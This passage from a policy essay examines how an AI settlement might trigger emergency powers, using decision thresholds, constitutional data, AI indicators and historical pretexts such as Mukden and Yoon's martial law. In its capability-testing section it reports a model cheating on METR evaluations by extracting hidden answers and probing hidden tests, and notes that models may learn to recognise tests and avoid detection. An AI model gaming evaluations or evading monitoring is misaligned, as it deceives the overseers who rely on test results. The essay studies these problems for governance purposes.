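If *L* is 100 and *C* is 5, the threshold is 5/105, or 4.8%. An honest body should therefore sometimes act on a danger that probably doesn't exist. When it correctly puts the probability at 5%, it is right to act, although 19 in 20 of these cases will be false alarms, so even a long run of false alarms is only weak evidence of bad faith.

The threshold is low because *C* is small compared with *L*, which seems plausible for an order that halts one training run for two weeks. But a false alarm that leads to an override could set off a race between the members. If that race were as bad as the emergency, the threshold would be 50%.

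Now suppose that the invoker decides, and that it also gains *G* from holding the powers, whether or not the emergency is real. It acts when *pL* − (1 − *p*)*C* + *G* is above zero, which means when:

*p* > (*C* − *G*) / (*C* + *L*)

With *G* at 3, the threshold falls from 4.8% to 1.9%. With *G* at 5, which equals the cost of a false alarm, the invoker acts at any probability above zero. With a larger gain, it would act even if it knew that nothing was wrong. This happens even though the invoker counts everyone else's losses in full. An invoker that ignored some of the harm to its rivals would have an even lower threshold.

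A given gain distorts the decision most when false alarms do little harm. If *C* were 100 rather than 5, a gain of 3 would lower the threshold only from 50% to 48.5%. So a small private interest can most easily corrupt the use of powers that an honest body should use readily. The gain from an override, however, would probably be much larger than 3.

An honest decision and a self-interested one look the same to outsiders, because in either case the invoker can truthfully say that the danger was unlikely but very serious. Penalties can offset *G*, but it is simpler to give the decision to a body that gains nothing from the powers.

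Sometimes *G* is negative. The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, studied 79 countries and found that more terrorist incidents made a state of emergency more likely, but governments were less likely to declare one in an election year. They suppose that governments expect emergencies to be unpopular. With *G* at −3, the threshold rises to 7.6%, and a government would leave some real emergencies undeclared to protect its votes.

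*C* is also easy to underestimate. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020) examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found them 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Some of those governments were probably already undermining democracy and declared the emergency for that purpose, so the emergencies themselves may have caused less of the damage than the figure suggests.

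### What national constitutions do

Most constitutions name the kinds of event that can justify an emergency and leave the rest to judgement. The Constitutional Design Group's *State of Emergency* (2011) used data from the Comparative Constitutions Project, which collects constitutions written since 1789. Emergency provisions appeared in 522 of the 640 constitutions in its sample, many of which are defunct. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) used the same project's data to compare 1950 with 2017.

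| Ground for an emergency | Constitutional Design Group, all periods | Bjørnskov and Voigt, 1950 | Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| War or aggression | 56% | 32% | 49% |
| Internal security | 46% | 32% | 39% |
| General danger | 33% | 17% | 26% |
| National disaster | 21% | 7% | 38% |
| Economic emergency | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Threat to the constitutional system | No figure | 0% | 4% |

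The shares are percentages of constitutions with emergency provisions. The two counts use different samples, so the 1950 and 2017 columns are best compared only with each other. The lists of grounds grew longer between those years. By Bjørnskov and Voigt's count, the average such constitution named about one ground in 1950 and about 1.7 in 2011.

Many of these lists are less restrictive than they look. "General danger" covers wording as loose as "compelling circumstance". South Africa's constitution lists war, invasion, insurrection, disorder and natural disaster, and adds "or other public emergency". Under Fiji's 1990 constitution, the president had only to be "satisfied" that a grave emergency existed, which made his state of mind the trigger. None of the sample clauses that the Constitutional Design Group reprints defines an emergency by a number, so constitutions offer little evidence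 on how well numeric triggers work.

The power to declare an emergency usually belongs to one person, the head of state, who held it under 22 of 37 emergency constitutions (59%) in 1950 and 129 of 159 (81%) in 2017. Over the same period, the share that required another body's approval rose from 44% to 56%. But in 29 of the 522 constitutions in the 2011 count, the approving body was the government or cabinet, so approval is not always an outside check. By 2017, about 36% of constitutions set a time limit and let the legislature decide on extensions, up from just under 19% in 1979.

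At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014, and at least 125 governments declared one on health grounds during the COVID-19 pandemic. Few of those countries can have faced the mortal danger to the state that Schmitt had in mind. The usual emergency is much more ordinary, and drafters can foresee much more of it.

It is harder to say how many of the declarations were abusive. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and identified 115, or about 13%, as unlawful. This share is not a false-alarm rate, because a government can break its constitution while responding to a real disaster or follow the correct procedure for a threat it invented.

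In the same study, emergency declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second legislative chamber had to approve them, which is a reason for caution about adding more approvals. Perhaps governments bypassed a procedure they found too slow, or perhaps a longer procedure contained more steps to violate.

In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2024), Bjørnskov and Voigt also found that governments declare more emergencies over natural disasters when doing so is politically easier. They found no such effect for political turmoil. In *Emergencies* (2022), they concluded that governments most plausibly use natural disasters as a pretext to increase their power, and found that the damage to basic rights was greater where emergencies were easier to declare.

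An alleged secret AI project is more like political turmoil than a flood, because outsiders can't easily see it and the accuser and the accused are rivals. Procedural rules might therefore restrain governments least in the cases that matter most for an AI settlement. The comparison is loose, because a constitution binds one government with its own courts and voters, while an international settlement would bind several governments that share neither.

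### Combining rules and judgement

A closed list permits emergency powers only for certain kinds of event. Somebody must still decide whether a listed event has occurred, but the invoker can no longer argue that something not on the list is grave enough. There is some evidence for keeping such lists short. Among 97 emergencies that governments declared over domestic events, Bjørnskov and colleagues found unlawful ones more likely where the constitution allowed more grounds. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) similarly found that more permissive provisions went with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour during the pandemic. These findings are surprising, since a permissive constitution makes more things lawful. But governments that intend to abuse emergency powers may also write themselves permissive constitutions, so a shorter list might not have restrained them.

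Drafters can also require a designated body to meet within, say, 48 hours of a measurement crossing a set threshold and vote on whether to grant the powers. A false reading then leads only to an unnecessary meeting, so the parties can set the threshold low and catch more real emergencies. Requiring a meeting would fix a weakness in the EU's AI Act, under which the Commission may ignore an expert panel's alert. A party invoking the clause could still exaggerate to get the meeting, but it would then have to persuade members who can ask for the raw data.

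If the body may meet and declare an emergency when the threshold has not been crossed, the threshold serves only as a warning, and a determined majority can act without it. Requiring the threshold to be crossed first limits the majority, but it also prevents a vote on any danger that the measurement misses. The stricter rule seems better for an override, because the members cannot undo a training run, but the looser rule is probably safe enough for a short halt.

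Under a third design, emergency powers begin automatically when a measurement crosses a set threshold, unless a body sets the result aside and publishes its reasons. This is the quickest of the three designs because nobody has to vote first. It suits an automatic halt, in which training stops when a test result crosses the threshold and restarts early only if the body explains why the result was misleading. The same design would be reckless for an override that permits training, because a party that could manipulate the measurement could train until somebody objected.

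The duty to publish reasons helps later review most, because it lets outsiders compare decisions and notice when a body treats similar evidence differently. Lutnick's letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave no reasons. Some evidence will be secret, and a body could use that as an excuse not to explain its decision, so the clause should at least require it to publish which condition it found to be met and who saw the evidence.

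Review after the fact cannot replace a well-designed trigger. *Clarity Before Crisis* (2026), a law-review essay on emergency powers in American financial regulation, argues that courts cannot reliably assess crisis conditions in real time. It says the main problem is statutes that let regulators act quickly without clear legal or factual limits, rather than the existence of the powers.

### Dangers of a new kind

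Even a well-chosen threshold becomes unreliable when a new kind of danger appears, because the right threshold depends on how common real emergencies are. In the earlier example, the evidence score *s* averages 0 in calm times and 2 in an emergency. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a real emergency before seeing the score are multiplied by e^(2*s* − 2) to give the updated odds. With *C* at 5 and *L* at 100, acting is worthwhile once the updated odds exceed 0.05.

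The best trigger is a score of about 1.8 if one reading in a hundred comes from a real emergency, and about 0.6 if one in ten does. Parties that set the trigger at 1.8 when 0.6 was right would miss 42% of emergencies instead of 8%.

Health officials can estimate how often emergencies occur from past outbreaks. AI emergencies have no comparable record, and experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten. Setting a numeric trigger for a new danger therefore also requires a good deal of judgement. The advantage of such a trigger is that the parties make that judgement together, before any of them knows whom it will favour.

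Schmitt's point about foresight still partly holds, because some future danger will be on nobody's list and no existing measurement will detect it. A settlement can allow for this with a general ground, such as "any other grave danger from AI", if a stricter procedure compensates for the vaguer wording. For this ground, the settlement might require a larger majority, set a shorter term, and permit only measures that add restraint, such as halting a class of training runs.

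That would still not cover an unforeseen danger that the members could counter only by training a more powerful model. A general ground for overrides would cover it, but would also give every member a standing excuse to resume training, and members seem likely to use that excuse far more often than such a danger arises.

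## Choosing and measuring the indicators that trigger emergency powers

A threshold needs a quantity to apply to, and AI offers several candidates. An indicator for a crisis clause should pass four tests:

1. Rival parties can observe it, or at least check each other's readings.
2. It tracks the danger, so that it is high when there is an emergency and low when there isn't.
3. Interested parties cannot easily move it.
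4. It arrives early enough for the emergency powers to be of use.

The first two resemble Finke's requirements that a condition for relaxing an agreement be verifiable and accurate. He treats resistance to manipulation as part of accuracy and has no test for speed, presumably because treaties don't need to be relaxed within days. He ranks accuracy first, sovereignty second and verifiability third. Verifiability should probably rank higher for an emergency trigger, because a party that cannot check a claim in time can only trust it or ignore it.

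The grades below are rough judgements.

| Indicator | Who holds the data | Can rivals observe it? | Does it track the danger? | Is it hard to move? | Does it arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number and location of AI chips | Chip makers, data-centre owners, intelligence agencies | Fairly well | Weakly | Fairly hard | Often months ahead |
| Computing power used in training | Developers, data-centre owners | With monitoring on site | Moderately, and less each year | Moderately hard | During the run |
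| Capability evaluations | Developers and the testers they admit | Only with access to the model | More directly than the others | Easier to lower than to raise | Late in training or afterwards |
| Serious incidents | Developers, victims, regulators | Partly | Only for dangers that have begun to cause harm | Easy to hide | After some harm |
| AI's share of AI research | Developers | Hardly at all | Perhaps well, but nobody knows | Easy | Perhaps early |

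None of the five passes every test, and outsiders have the most trouble seeing the ones closest to the danger.

### Chips and training runs

Chips are the easiest to check. Scher and colleagues rely on the fact that AI chips are expensive and specialised, that their supply chain is concentrated, and that frontier training needs thousands of them. The coalition they propose would track new chips as they are produced and find existing ones through company reports, intelligence work, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Miotti's earlier draft treaty, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have states report their own large concentrations of hardware and leave the rules for independent inspections to later negotiation.

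Only some of this evidence could support a verifiable trigger. Both sides can examine shipping records or a building's electricity use, but an intelligence agency will rarely show a rival how it intercepted a phone call. A clause could allow secret intelligence to justify an inspection, but require the inspectors' own findings to justify emergency powers.

A count of chips also reveals little about their use, since the same cluster can run an existing model to answer customers' questions or train a new one. Scher and colleagues would therefore monitor what the chips are doing, starting with which of these two uses they are put to.

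Training runs are a more direct indicator of danger. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Miotti proposed the same ban, with regulation starting at 10^21. The developer and the data centre's owner hold the records, so a rival state needs on-site monitoring or an inspector it trusts to check them.

A fixed limit becomes outdated because better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same amount of computing. Suppose the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After *t* years, a run at limit *L* would achieve what takes *L* × 3^*t* today. After two years, a lawful run of 10^24 would match a run of 9 × 10^24 today, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 needed. After a little over four years, a run of 10^22, which nobody would monitor, could match one at today's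 limit.

The threefold rate is only an illustration, but all three proposals predict change in this direction. Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better algorithms, which should slow the change, but a better algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre.

Miotti proposes a conference at least once a year to review the limit. If its members cannot agree, the old limit stands. The parties could instead write a schedule that lowers the limit every year unless they vote to stop it, so that a deadlock would lead to the more cautious outcome.

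However, a lower limit is harder to police. To hold capability constant in the example, the limit must fall to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years. A month-long run takes nearly 800 H100 chips at the original limit but only about 87 at the lower one. Far more companies and universities could own 87 chips, and inspectors would have to find all of these owners.

### Tests of what a model can do

A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would avoid using computing power as a stand-in for them. Finke mentions an AI system's ability to copy itself without help, or to carry out cyberattacks at a certain level, as possible grounds for restriction. He adds that nobody has a definition of capability levels that holds up against people trying to get around it. Even when nobody is trying to do so, the result can depend heavily on who does the measuring.

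In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it submitted code designed to reveal hidden tests.

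METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave the model a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. If a settlement had set its trigger at a 40-hour working week, the model's estimated time horizon would have been below the trigger under the first scoring rule and above it under the other two.

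METR regarded none of these figures as robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but this conclusion still rested on judgement, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had supplied.

It isn't obvious how a crisis clause should score a model that cheats on a test. Cheating doesn't show that the model can do a week of honest programming, but breaking into its own test does show some skill at hacking, which matters if the feared emergency is a cyberattack. METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. The parties would need to agree on the scoring rule, prompts and task wording before anyone knew the result.

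They would also need testers whose conclusions the developer could not block. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on its confidential information. METR reports that the company's review was informally limited to confidentiality and changed no conclusions, but warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

A trigger that counts misbehaviour could also show fewer problems just as the danger grows. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, and would worry more if later models did so far less often, because they might have learned to avoid detection. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

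The software around a model can affect its result as much as the scoring method does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and a "harness" is the program that connects a model to them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The other uses OpenAI-designed features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting.

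OpenAI had complained about the standard approach in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that when Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for Sol. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large improvement, but anyone making the case for an emergency could have quoted the more alarming jump from 7.8% to 99.9% without stating a false number.

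ARC Prize defends both harnesses because the standard one allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. The second matters more for a crisis clause, since a state that wanted to misuse a model would use the best tools it had. OpenAI wanted the higher score, but a developer that would have to stop training if its score reached a threshold would have good reason to prefer the standard harness.

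A high score is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than a low one. If independent testers reproduce a high score without cheating, the model almost certainly has the ability being tested. A low score may only mean that the testers used poor tools or too little effort. The parties could therefore agree to count the highest score that any accredited tester can reproduce. This would also give each party a reason to test its rivals' models thoroughly.

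The exception is a model that has seen the answers in training. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent this, which is why Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a widely used index of model performance, keeps some of its test data private. But parties to a settlement would then have to trust whoever holds the questions.

Scales can also change or reach their upper limit. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and its makers recalculate the whole index as they add models, so earlier scores can move by a few points, according to Globaia. Unless a treaty fixed the version of the index, a model could cross a limit written in those points without changing. A test on which models already score near the maximum, as Astra does on ARC-AGI-3, can register little further progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that an earlier model,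 Claude Mythos Preview, could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what METR could measure without new tasks. No one could have verified a trigger of 100 hours on the same test.

The parties could set thresholds at two levels to get early warning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, in which "yellow lines" call for more oversight and "red lines" can stop development or release. In a settlement, crossing a yellow line could oblige the declaring body to order a second evaluation by other testers before anyone had to decide about emergency powers.

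### Serious incidents

Incidents are easier to explain to the public than benchmark scores, and several governments already collect reports of them. Zhang and colleagues compare their reporting deadlines. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents.

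Members of a settlement would have to agree to share these reports with each other and to classify incidents on one scale. China's guidelines, for instance, sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Without a common definition, one country might report a "serious incident" where another would see a routine fault.

The count also depends on what the parties treat as an incident. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's figures for the AI agents that do research inside the company. In August 2026 one monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions, or more than 20,000 out of over a billion. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. The parties could count 50 incidents or 100,000 in the same week, depending on which stage they used. A company that improved its monitoring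 would also catch more incidents, and so seem more dangerous than before.

An incident trigger suits powers that contain harm, such as withdrawing a model that is already attacking hospitals. It is much less suited to preventing a disaster that no smaller incident would precede. Finke doubts that a lack of incidents under limits would show that development without limits is safe. Similarly, a year without incidents would be poor evidence that nobody was secretly training a dangerous model.

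### How much AI research AI does

If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, capabilities could rise so quickly that institutions would have only days or weeks to respond. Measuring how much of that work AI systems do might give the earliest warning of such a fast takeoff, but the figures come from the laboratories themselves.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the measure on internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, or "leads", the AI does most of a task from a general request while a human supervises. At AL3, it does large chunks of the work under close direction.

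Claude reached at least AL3 in more than 90% of the work, AL4 in 26%, and AL5 in none of it. A trigger set at "half of AI research" would therefore already have been met at AL3, but not at AL4 or AL5.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a threshold at which its measurements would trigger limits. It also cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, some of whom doubted that anyone could define a useful red line. One respondent thought that a more concrete line would be a worse proxy for the danger. This is the same conflict between the first two tests, and it seems worst for this indicator.

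Outside verification is at an early stage. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are to come from several organisations, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, and could check whether the ratings match the records. Their findings would satisfy a rival government only if it trusted the evaluators or could appoint some of its own.

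Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements. Several need less interpretation than a rating of who "leads", such as the share of research spending that goes on computing instead of staff, and how a company divides its computing between different kinds of research. Governments could collect these confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. An accountant could check the spending figure, although it would also rise if chips became more expensive.

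Bodkin and colleagues would test people instead. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and ask the responsible staff to explain it without AI assistance. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. This gives a definite threshold, which the percentages lack, but the test measures whether humans understand the work, and a team could understand a system that is still dangerous. Grading the explanations would also require judgement. The test would probably be too narrow to trigger emergency powers, though repeated failures at one laboratory would be a reasonable ground for closer inspection.

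### Two numeric triggers outside AI

The World Bank's pandemic bonds, sold in 2017, show how a verifiable trigger can be too slow. Investors earned high interest, but would lose some or all of their money to poor countries if an outbreak met published conditions. For a coronavirus, the riskier class of bonds required at least 250 deaths, at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries, a growing number of cases, and twelve weeks since the outbreak began.

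The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The outbreak had met both conditions on deaths by about the end of February, but the required twelve weeks did not end until late March. An outside firm confirmed in April that the outbreak had met every condition. On 27 April, 88 days after the declaration, the bank's facility allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries.

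Before the pandemic, Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, had argued in *Pandemic bonds: designed to fail in Ebola* (2019) that the conditions made payment too unlikely and too late. An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo killed more than 2,000 people without releasing the bond money, because the conditions also required 20 deaths in a second country. The bank replied that it had designed the insurance for large outbreaks that cross borders, and that a separate cash fund had paid towards the Ebola response.

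That is a fair defence of the bonds as insurance, but it doesn't excuse how slowly they paid out. Death counts were public, and neither investors nor the bank could easily influence them, so the trigger did well on the first and third tests. Each added condition protected investors against a false alarm, but the outbreak had to meet all of them, so the slowest one determined the payout date. A late payout can still buy medicine, but an order to halt a training run is of little use once the run has finished.

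Stock-market circuit breakers are much faster. They stop trading automatically when an index moves by a set percentage, so they resemble a clause that halts AI training when a measurement crosses a threshold. China introduced one in January 2016. A 5% move in an index of large companies paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The rule closed the market on 4 January, its first day, and again on 7 January, after less than 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. The regulator didn't think the rule had been the main cause of the market's fall, but acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before trading stops.

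The American rule pauses trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, pauses it again at 13%, and ends the day's trading at 20%. The 7% pause took effect on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the index never reached the 13% level. A working group of the exchanges, which were judging their own rule, later concluded that the pauses had calmed the market, and regulators kept the rule.

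The spacing of the thresholds probably explains part of the difference. Chinese shares had repeatedly moved by 5% in a day during 2015, and only two percentage points separated the pause from the closure. In the American system, six points separated the first pause from the second. For AI, this suggests setting the first threshold outside the range of ordinary progress and the next far enough beyond it that people have time to check the reading. A magnet effect is also possible, since a developer expecting a halt might hurry to finish a training run first.

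The comparison has limits. No AI indicator is visible to everyone every second, as share prices are. China could also scrap a bad rule overnight, while the members of a settlement would have to negotiate its removal.

### Combining indicators

Since each indicator is unreliable alone, a clause could require several to agree. Take three independent indicators, each of which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no emergency and detects 90% of real ones. Suppose the trigger requires at least two of the three. The chance of a false alarm is the chance that exactly two are wrong plus the chance that all three are:

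3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%

The chance of detecting a real emergency is:

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972, or about 97%

This rule reduces both missed emergencies and false alarms, which moving the threshold on a single indicator cannot do. If any one indicator were enough to trigger emergency powers, detection would rise to 99.9%, but false alarms would rise to 14%. If all three had to agree, as with the conditions on the pandemic bonds, false alarms would almost disappear, but detection would drop to 73%.

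The gain is larger when the parties take readings often. With independent monthly readings, a single indicator has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, compared with about 8% under the two-of-three rule.

This depends on the indicators being independent. Suppose two of the three come from the same source and always agree. If that source falsely signals an emergency, those two indicators are enough to trigger the powers. If it signals no emergency, the third indicator can't trigger them alone. The result depends only on the shared source, so the rule is back to 5% false alarms and 90% detection.

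Partial overlap also makes the trigger less reliable. If all three indicators repeat one common reading a fifth of the time, and are independent otherwise, the false-alarm rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.725%, or about 1.6%, more than double the rate for independent indicators. Detection falls slightly, to just under 96%.

Three AI indicators can easily look independent but share a source. A developer's computing logs, its capability tests and its estimate of how much research AI does measure different things, but the same company produces all three. If that company can invoke the emergency powers, or wants to deceive a party that can, it controls all three readings. A better set would combine shipping and electricity records for chips, capability tests run by outsiders with secret questions, and incident reports from victims. Even these could fail together if one intelligence agency supplied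 the evidence for two of them, so the clause should specify who collects each reading as well as what it measures.

Even if the indicators are independent, a real emergency may move fewer than two of them. A laboratory that found a much better algorithm might train a dangerous model on a few dozen chips and cause no incident until it was too late. Only the capability tests could reveal the model, if anyone was able to run them. A single alarming reading should therefore be enough to force an inspection or a meeting of the declaring body, and the two-of-three rule should apply only to the emergency powers.

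## Staged, provoked and hidden emergencies

Even a trigger that every party can check doesn't prevent abuse if one of them can cause the event. Inspectors may all agree that a power grid failed, and when, without knowing who attacked it. An interested party can manipulate the facts behind an emergency in four ways:

- Staging: the invoker carries out the event itself and blames someone else.
- Provoking: the invoker goads a rival into a real hostile act, then cites that act.
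- Relabelling: the invoker calls an ordinary or doubtful event an emergency.
- Hiding: someone conceals a real danger, usually to escape a restriction.

Hiding causes missed emergencies, and the other three cause false alarms, although a successful provocation can create a real emergency. To expose staging, others must find the culprit, whereas a provocation requires them to examine what the invoker did in the preceding weeks.

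### Two staged attacks and a doubtful one

On 18 September 1931, Japanese army officers set off a small explosion beside a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, in north-eastern China. They blamed Chinese soldiers, and the army used the explosion to justify seizing the city and then the rest of Manchuria. The League of Nations sent a commission under Lord Lytton, which reached Manchuria the following April. In its report of October 1932, the commission noted that the next train had arrived on time and rejected Japan's claim of self-defence. It did not say who had laid the explosive, and did not need to, because the damage was too slight to justify an invasion whoever had caused it. But by then Japan had set up a puppet state in Manchuria.

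On 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Poles seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border, and broadcast a short message in Polish. They left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a Polish sympathiser whom the police had arrested the day before. Germany invaded Poland the next morning. Hitler had told his generals on 22 August that he would supply a pretext and that it need not be credible. No drafting could have stopped him, because safeguards in an emergency clause only restrain a party that still wants others to believe it is acting lawfully.

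In 1964, the US government treated a doubtful report of an attack in the Gulf of Tonkin as fact. North Vietnamese boats did attack the destroyer Maddox on 2 August. Two nights later, the Maddox and a second destroyer reported another attack. Within hours, the commander on the scene cabled that many of the reported torpedoes looked doubtful and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. President Johnson ordered air strikes that night, and on 7 August Congress authorised him to use force in South-East Asia. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the NSA, later concluded that the second attack never happened and that agency staff had left out most of the intercepts that suggested this. He found that the false alarm began as an honest mistake, which officials then covered up without any order from the White House.

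### Martial law in South Korea

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. In a televised address he accused liberal lawmakers of being "anti-state" forces who sympathised with North Korea. But his specific complaints were about impeachments of senior officials and cuts to his budget, according to KIOS's *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (2026). Soldiers and police surrounded the National Assembly, but enough lawmakers got past them to form a quorum and vote unanimously to lift martial law, which ended after about six hours, according to The Japan News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Receives Life Sentence for Imposing Martial Law* (2026). The legal scholar Won, in *A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea*, describes the Assembly's power to demand an end to martial law as a safeguard in the 1987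 constitution.

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025 by eight votes to none. According to its spoken ruling (English translation in The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*), he could declare martial law only if a war or an equivalent emergency had actually occurred and severely disrupted public order and government, and armed force was needed.

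The court checked Yoon's claims against dates and documents. The Assembly had introduced 22 impeachment motions during his term, but only two impeachment cases were still open when he declared martial law. The bills he objected to had not taken effect, because he had sent them back or withheld them. The disputed budget was for 2025 and had passed only in committee. He also cited suspicions of election fraud, and the court replied that suspicions alone do not amount to a crisis.

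The court concluded that no crisis justifying Yoon's decision to declare martial law "objectively existed". He had relabelled a political dispute as an emergency using mostly true facts, since the impeachments and budget cuts were real. The court thought his view of the Assembly's conduct deserved political respect, but his sincerity could not satisfy the conditions for martial law, though it might have under Fiji's 1990 constitution.

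An AI settlement could adapt this objective test. Hong, in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, quotes the written decision as allowing emergency action only in an actual crisis, "not merely in anticipation of a possible crisis". With AI, the members may need to act before any harm occurs. The drafters could keep the test objective by requiring proof of a specific warning sign, such as an undeclared training run above the limit, instead of proof of the disaster.

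The prior checks on Yoon's declaration failed. The cabinet had to deliberate first, but he only told the prime minister and nine other members what he was about to do. They did not sign the declaration, and he did not promptly notify the Assembly. The Assembly's vote afterwards worked, but only just. Yoon had ordered troops to "break down the door and pull out those inside" before the lawmakers reached a quorum. The court credited the quick vote to resistance by citizens and half-hearted obedience by soldiers and police. An international council could avoid the danger of troops removing its members before a vote by letting them vote from their own capitals.

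*South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (Won, 2025) lists the past abuses of emergency power that the court recalled, from Rhee Syngman's in 1952 to Chun Doo-hwan's in 1980. Korean courts ruled against earlier emergency decrees only after the country had become a democracy. In Yoon's case the court ruled within four months, which would still be too slow to stop a three-week training run.

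### The drones over Pyongyang

Two months before Yoon declared martial law, North Korea accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang to drop propaganda leaflets. The South's defence minister first denied it, and his ministry then said it could neither confirm nor deny the claim. Prosecutors later charged that Yoon had ordered the flights to draw North Korea into an attack he could use as a pretext.

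On 12 June 2026 a Seoul district court convicted former president Yoon and sentenced him to 30 years in prison. It found that he and the other defendants had wanted to cause either an armed provocation, "such as a local conflict", or a security crisis from heightened tension, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon sentenced to 30 years in prison in drone infiltration case* (2026). Yeo (2026) reported in *Yoon convicted in North Korea drone case* that the head of military counterintelligence had also taken steps to keep the operation secret.

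The Seoul High Court cut the sentence to 23 years on 4 December 2026 but upheld the central finding that Yoon had approved the flights to create the conditions for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). It also ruled that aiding the enemy requires actual harm to the country's military interests, not just a risk of it. Reports differ on how much harm the court found. The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon’s jail sentence in North Korea drone case* mentions harm to military interests "in various ways", while Shin and Lee, in *Court cuts Yoon’s sentence to 23 years*, report that the judges saw too little proof of danger to lives or of military and diplomatic disadvantage.

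Yoon denies that the flights had any connection with martial law and says they were a response to North Korean balloons carrying rubbish. His lawyers plan to appeal to the Supreme Court, so the finding of provocation is not final.

Yoon's conviction for leading an insurrection isn't final either. A district court sentenced him to life in February 2026, mainly because he had sent troops to the Assembly. It treated his wish to correct a national crisis as a motive that could not excuse the act: "One cannot steal a candle simply because one is reading the Bible" (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-President Yoon found guilty of leading insurrection, sentenced to life* (2026)). The appeal ruling is due on 26 January 2027 (The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026)). But the Supreme Court already called the martial law declaration itself unconstitutional and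 illegal in November 2026, when it sent back the case of a former prime minister (Anews' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (2026)).

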